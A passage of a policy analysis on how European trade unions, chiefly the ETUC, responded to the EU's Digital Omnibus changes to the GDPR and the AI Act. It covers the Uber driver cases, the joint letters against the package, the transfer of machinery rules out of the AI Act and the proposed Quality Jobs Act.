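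Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for data protection, rejects the charge of deregulation. He said in November 2026 that simplification does not mean "lowering standards or weakening protections" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). His claim is inconsistent with the Commission's own wording, at least on access requests.

### The ETUI's test on past cases

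Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec tested the amendments in a 2026 study for the ETUI. They examined how four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement by a regulator or a successful legal claim would have turned out under the Commission's text. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company.

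Six drivers asked Uber for their data and for information about how its systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Drivers brought a similar case against Ola. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

Under the amended Article 12, the companies could have argued that the drivers were seeking evidence for an employment dispute. Earlier in the litigation, they had accused the drivers of abusing the right of access, and a lower court rejected that argument in 2021. The Commission's text would give it a firmer basis. The drivers could still answer that learning how software uses their data is a data protection purpose in itself. That answer would work better for a question about ratings than for a request for trip records to support a wage claim.

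Four drivers also challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, nor proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Article 22 raises four questions about such a case:

1. **Did software decide alone?** The court's finding on human intervention answers this for the three drivers. The amendment would not change the answer.
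2. **Was the effect serious?** Losing the account cut off the drivers' income from Uber. The amendment would not change this either.
3. **Did an exception apply?** Uber could argue that automated decisions were necessary for its contract with drivers. Under the current test, the drivers can reply that trained staff could have judged the fraud signals equally well. Under the new test, automation can be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", so that reply would no longer be enough.
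4. **Did the drivers have safeguards?** They would keep the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision.

The drivers' success on the first question would therefore help them less, because Uber could admit that software had decided alone and argue that the law allowed it. The study correctly concludes that this would strengthen Uber's legal position, but Uber would not necessarily have won. It would still have to prove necessity, and a company can need software to detect fraud quickly without needing it to close an account permanently. The drivers could also complain that nobody had heard them. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the data protection authorities wanted Article 22 to remain a ban in principle with exceptions.

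This method can show which arguments a company would gain and at what point in a case, but not how judges would interpret the new wording or how many workers would lose a claim. Because workers or regulators had succeeded in all four cases, the study could identify ways the amendments would hurt workers but was unlikely to identify ways they would help. It also did not measure what companies would save. Gaudio and Nogarede found hardly any cases on Article 22 outside the platform economy, so the change might affect few lawsuits, although some employers may obey the current rule without being sued.

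The Platform Work Directive of 2024 should also soon give stronger protection to drivers like those in the Uber cases, because it requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by the day before the deadline. Ponce Del Castillo argues that even with the directive in place, weaker GDPR rights would leave platform workers with fewer ways to obtain evidence. The amendment to Article 22 would matter more to warehouse and office workers, whom the directive does not cover.

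## The ETUC's allies and the outcome in Parliament and Council

Digital rights groups, consumer organisations and several ETUC members also opposed the Digital Omnibus. The ETUC shared many of their demands but did not sign any of three joint letters that the campaign groups EDRi and Access Now published between November 2025 and April 2026.

### Who signed the joint letters

In the first letter, from November 2025, 127 signatories warned of the "biggest rollback" of digital rights. The version in EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* has 133. The signatories asked the Commission to stop reopening the GDPR and the AI Act, which is close to the ETUC's later demand for withdrawal. They included EPSU, the federation of public service unions and one of the ETUC's ten federations, and two of the ETUC's national members, the Austrian confederation ÖGB and Serbia's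 Nezavisnost. CESI, a European confederation outside the ETUC, also signed.

The second letter, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* from February 2026, asked legislators only to keep the requirement in Article 49(2) of the AI Act that providers register systems they judge not to be high-risk. It cited the Commission's estimate that registration takes at most two and a half hours and costs a company €100. EPSU signed again, as did younion, an Austrian union of municipal workers. Ponce Del Castillo of the ETUI signed as an individual.

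No union signed the third letter, in which about 40 organisations asked Parliament and Council on 15 April 2026 to reject the AI omnibus.

EPSU had been campaigning against the omnibuses for longer. In September 2025, EPSU and six other organisations launched a statement against deregulation, which 470 organisations signed. EPSU's general secretary, Jan Willem Goudriaan, said then that the omnibuses "should be withdrawn". The ETUC was not one of the seven initiators. It may have signed the statement, but CAN Europe's *470 organisations denounce deregulation campaign* (2025) names only the initiators.

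These letters show that some of the ETUC's members worked with campaign groups, but not that the ETUC itself did, because a federation's signature does not commit the confederation. As a social partner, the ETUC can take its case directly to the Commission, which may make open letters less useful to it.

Signs of coordination are clearer inside the union movement. On 6 May 2026 industriAll Europe, the ETUC's federation for manufacturing, mining and energy, wrote to Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI omnibus. Two days later the ETUC published a statement with the same two objections and some nearly identical phrases. Both warned, for example, of hollowing out a pillar of the EU's "horizontal approach to trustworthy and safe" AI.

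### How the AI omnibus became law

The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament held a committee vote on 18 March and a plenary vote on 26 March. The ETUC welcomed the plenary's decision to keep a duty on companies to promote their staff's understanding of AI, but objected to amendments in the same text that it said weakened workers' safety.

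Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in trilogue. A round on 29 April failed because of a dispute over Annex I, which lists product laws, including the one on machinery. The negotiators had little time because the original high-risk rules would start to apply on 2 August. They reached a deal on 7 May, after nine hours of talks in the third trilogue, as Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports. The deal also banned "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of people without their consent.

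Amnesty International and eight other groups called on Parliament and Council to reject the deal. The ETUC was more restrained. In *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, published on 8 May 2026, it criticised the treatment of machinery and asked lawmakers to preserve employment protections, but did not repeat its demand for withdrawal.

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council then gave its final approval. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

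| Issue | What unions wanted | What Parliament and Council did |
|---|---|---|
| The package | ETUC: withdraw all of it | Passed the AI omnibus; still working on the Data omnibus |
| High-risk rules | ETUC: no delay | Delayed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and 2 August 2028 for products |
| AI literacy | ETUC: keep companies' duty to promote it | Parliament voted in March to keep the duty |
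| Registration of self-exempted systems | EPSU and younion: keep it | Kept it |
| Machinery | ETUC and industriAll Europe: keep it under the AI Act's direct rules | Moved the requirements to machinery law |
| Definition of "safety component" | ETUC and industriAll Europe: do not narrow it | The ETUC still described a narrowing as "potential" after the regulation took effect |

Registration is the clearest success in the table. The consultancy iason, summarising the Council's account of the deal, lists it among the duties negotiators restored. But it may be less useful than before. EDRi and the other signatories complained in their April letter that both Parliament and Council wanted to leave some information out of the database, including a provider's reason for exempting its system. A works council could then find out that a vendor had exempted its CV-screening tool, but not why.

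### The dispute over machinery

The ETUC's most detailed criticism in 2026 concerned physical safety, which its November 2025 release had not mentioned. The Commission's original bill would have amended only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety regulation. Negotiators added the change to the Machinery Regulation later, after Parliament had proposed a broader overhaul of Annex I, so the ETUC could not have objected to it in November.

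The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI safety components in products covered by the laws listed in Section A of its Annex I. For products covered by the laws in Section B, the requirements have to come through the product law itself. The AI omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B and left the Commission to add requirements for AI through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. According to the ETUC, the Commission has until August 2028 to do so.

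ETUC Deputy General Secretary Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Confederal Secretary Giulio Romani explained their objection in Social Europe with the example of a warehouse forklift whose AI system is supposed to detect people in its path and apply the emergency brake. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him and the driver has to brake himself. The driver isn't told why the system failed, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act sets rules for such systems on matters like data and quality management, and that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent.

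The example shows why testing and records matter, but Ståhl and Romani exaggerate what the transfer alone changes. The AI Act's requirements did not yet apply to forklifts. Under the original timetable, they would have applied from August 2027. The general delay for products would have moved that date to August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A, and August 2028 is also the Commission's deadline for the replacement requirements. If the Commission meets that deadline and the new requirements apply at once, the transfer will not make workers wait any longer. Most of the gap that Ståhl and Romani describe therefore comes from the general delay.

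The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also partly addresses the problem with records. It requires control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour to allow data about safety decisions to be recorded and to keep that data for a year. But manufacturers may argue that a braking system that stops learning before it goes on sale is not self-evolving. The data is also meant to show authorities that the machine complies, rather than to help a safety representative investigate an accident.

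The transfer still creates a risk that the Commission could miss the deadline or copy the AI Act's requirements incompletely. industriAll Europe had asked Kokalari whether the final text would include a binding clause against any reduction in workers' protection. After the regulation took effect, Ståhl and Romani were still asking for a firm guarantee, although they acknowledge that the Commission has promised protection consistent with the AI Act.

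Lawmakers made the transfer to avoid duplicate rules. They wrote in Recital 42 of the regulation, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, that applying both laws together "might lead to overlaps". In *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), industriAll Europe replied that the AI Act already solved this problem because it let manufacturers check its requirements during the assessment that machinery law demands anyway, so a forklift maker, for example, would need only one procedure.

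This reply is convincing about paperwork but less so about substance, because a manufacturer that goes through one procedure may still have to satisfy two laws that define risk or documentation differently. It is hard to judge whether that burden was large enough to justify the transfer. industriAll Europe asked Kokalari for concrete evidence of the burden, and asked whether the Commission had assessed the effects on workers' safety.

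The unions may have avoided a larger change. industriAll Europe's letter also opposed moving other product laws and mentioned protective equipment for workers. The ETUC's statement on the deal two days later objected only to the removal of machinery.

Their second objection was to a narrower definition of "safety component". A forklift's braking system counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the forklift requires an outside safety assessment. Under a narrower definition, a manufacturer might describe the same system as driver assistance and avoid the high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani warn that collision avoidance and pedestrian recognition could be excluded in the same way.

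### The Data omnibus

The Data omnibus has moved more slowly. At first, the Council removed much of what had worried unions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise appeared to drop the new definitions of personal data and scientific research, along with the changes to the rule on automated decisions. In April the governments also rejected Article 88c, on legitimate interests and AI. That decision lasted only about five months, although Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* had presented it as final.

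In September 2026 a leaked draft from Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, brought the provision back as Article 88bis. The teachers' federation ETUCE urged governments to reject it. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) is mostly about children but also raises concerns about school staff. Schools use software that holds data on teaching, professional performance and communications, and ETUCE feared that weaker rules would expose staff to surveillance and algorithmic management. ETUCE also complained that the draft had removed safeguards in the Commission's version, including the right to object.

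The governments approved the Council's position, including Article 88bis, on 21 October. The right to object had returned by then, and Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that some countries had campaigned for it. But it is the ordinary right in Article 21 of the GDPR. The Austrian privacy group noyb points out in *AI* (2026) that this right would have applied even without the addition, and is correct that the addition gives people little. Under Article 21, a person who objects must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. A teacher who did not want a software company to train AI on recordings of her lessons would have a weaker claim than under the unconditional right in the Commission's text.

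On other points the Council moved towards the critics' position. It kept the current definition of personal data and added safeguards to the exception for sensitive data, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports. But Stroebele Romero found that under a draft of 2 October, coded data could still count as non-personal for certain recipients. This might benefit a software vendor that receives workers' scanning times without their names. The Council also supports changes to how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, so the dispute over workers' access requests continues.

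*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was not support for the unions' case.

Parliament plans to agree its position in February 2027, and trilogue can start only after that vote. The two members responsible for the bill disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, refuses to compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members.

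### The ETUC's influence

Several of the results match what unions wanted, but others wanted the same things, so the match does not show that the ETUC caused these results. An amendment whose author cites the ETUC, or a negotiator who credits it, would be better evidence.

Campaign groups led the public effort on registration, and the EESC, which includes employers, took a similar view. On the definition of personal data, the ETUC had even more powerful allies in national governments and the EU's data protection authorities, both of which had more direct influence on the Council than a union confederation. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* traces the governments' opposition to the new definition back to February 2026, when the data protection authorities issued their joint opinion against it. Lawmakers decided against the ETUC on machinery, where its criticism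 was most specific and most clearly its own.

The timing of the ETUC's public statements also makes it less likely that it had much influence on the AI omnibus. The ETUC commented on Parliament's position after the plenary vote, and on the deal the day after negotiators reached it. Ståhl and Romani's article appeared after the regulation was in force. industriAll Europe wrote only one day before the deal. The ETUC or its members may have lobbied earlier in private, and national unions may have influenced their own governments.

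### The Quality Jobs Act

After Parliament's vote in March, the ETUC put more emphasis on asking for a new law than on defending the AI Act. Schömann called the Act an important first step but said it "did little" to make companies respect workers' rights when they introduce AI. The ETUC wanted the Quality Jobs Act to fill that gap. In its reply to the Commission's first consultation, the ETUC (2026) had already listed algorithmic management and AI at work among the subjects needing binding legislation.

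The ETUC's demands go well beyond the AI Act rules that the omnibus delayed, which require notice to workers but not their agreement. The ETUC wants workers to have the right to challenge and overturn automated decisions, and unions to have a mandatory role when employers introduce AI. It also calls for employers to assess a system's risks before using it and for a ban on processing psychological data or personal data unrelated to work. If a scheduling system cut a worker's hours, for example, the AI Act might entitle her to an explanation, but under the ETUC's proposal she could also have the decision reversed.

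The ETUC also has allies in Parliament, which voted in December 2025 for EU action on algorithmic management. Groen's *Europe must deliver quality jobs for carbon-neutral economy* (2025) reports that two weeks earlier Sara Matthieu, a Green member from Belgium, had called for binding rules on algorithmic management in the Quality Jobs Act. Employers are less supportive. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök writes for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise that the law must focus on simplification, competitiveness and respect for national labour market models.

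The Commission has taken up the subject but has not committed to the ETUC's demands. Its second consultation of unions and employers ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered transparency in automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The Commission promised a proposal by the end of the year but had not published it by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters to demand a strong law. The three ETUC federations behind the rally, including the builders' federation EFBWW, asked for limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and more inspections. They did not mention AI, so demands about it will have to compete with these priorities for a place in the law.

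Even a strong proposal would take years to help workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and governments had until December 2026 to write it into national law. At the same pace, new rules on AI at work would apply to employers from around the end of 2031, four years after the delayed high-risk rules are due to start.
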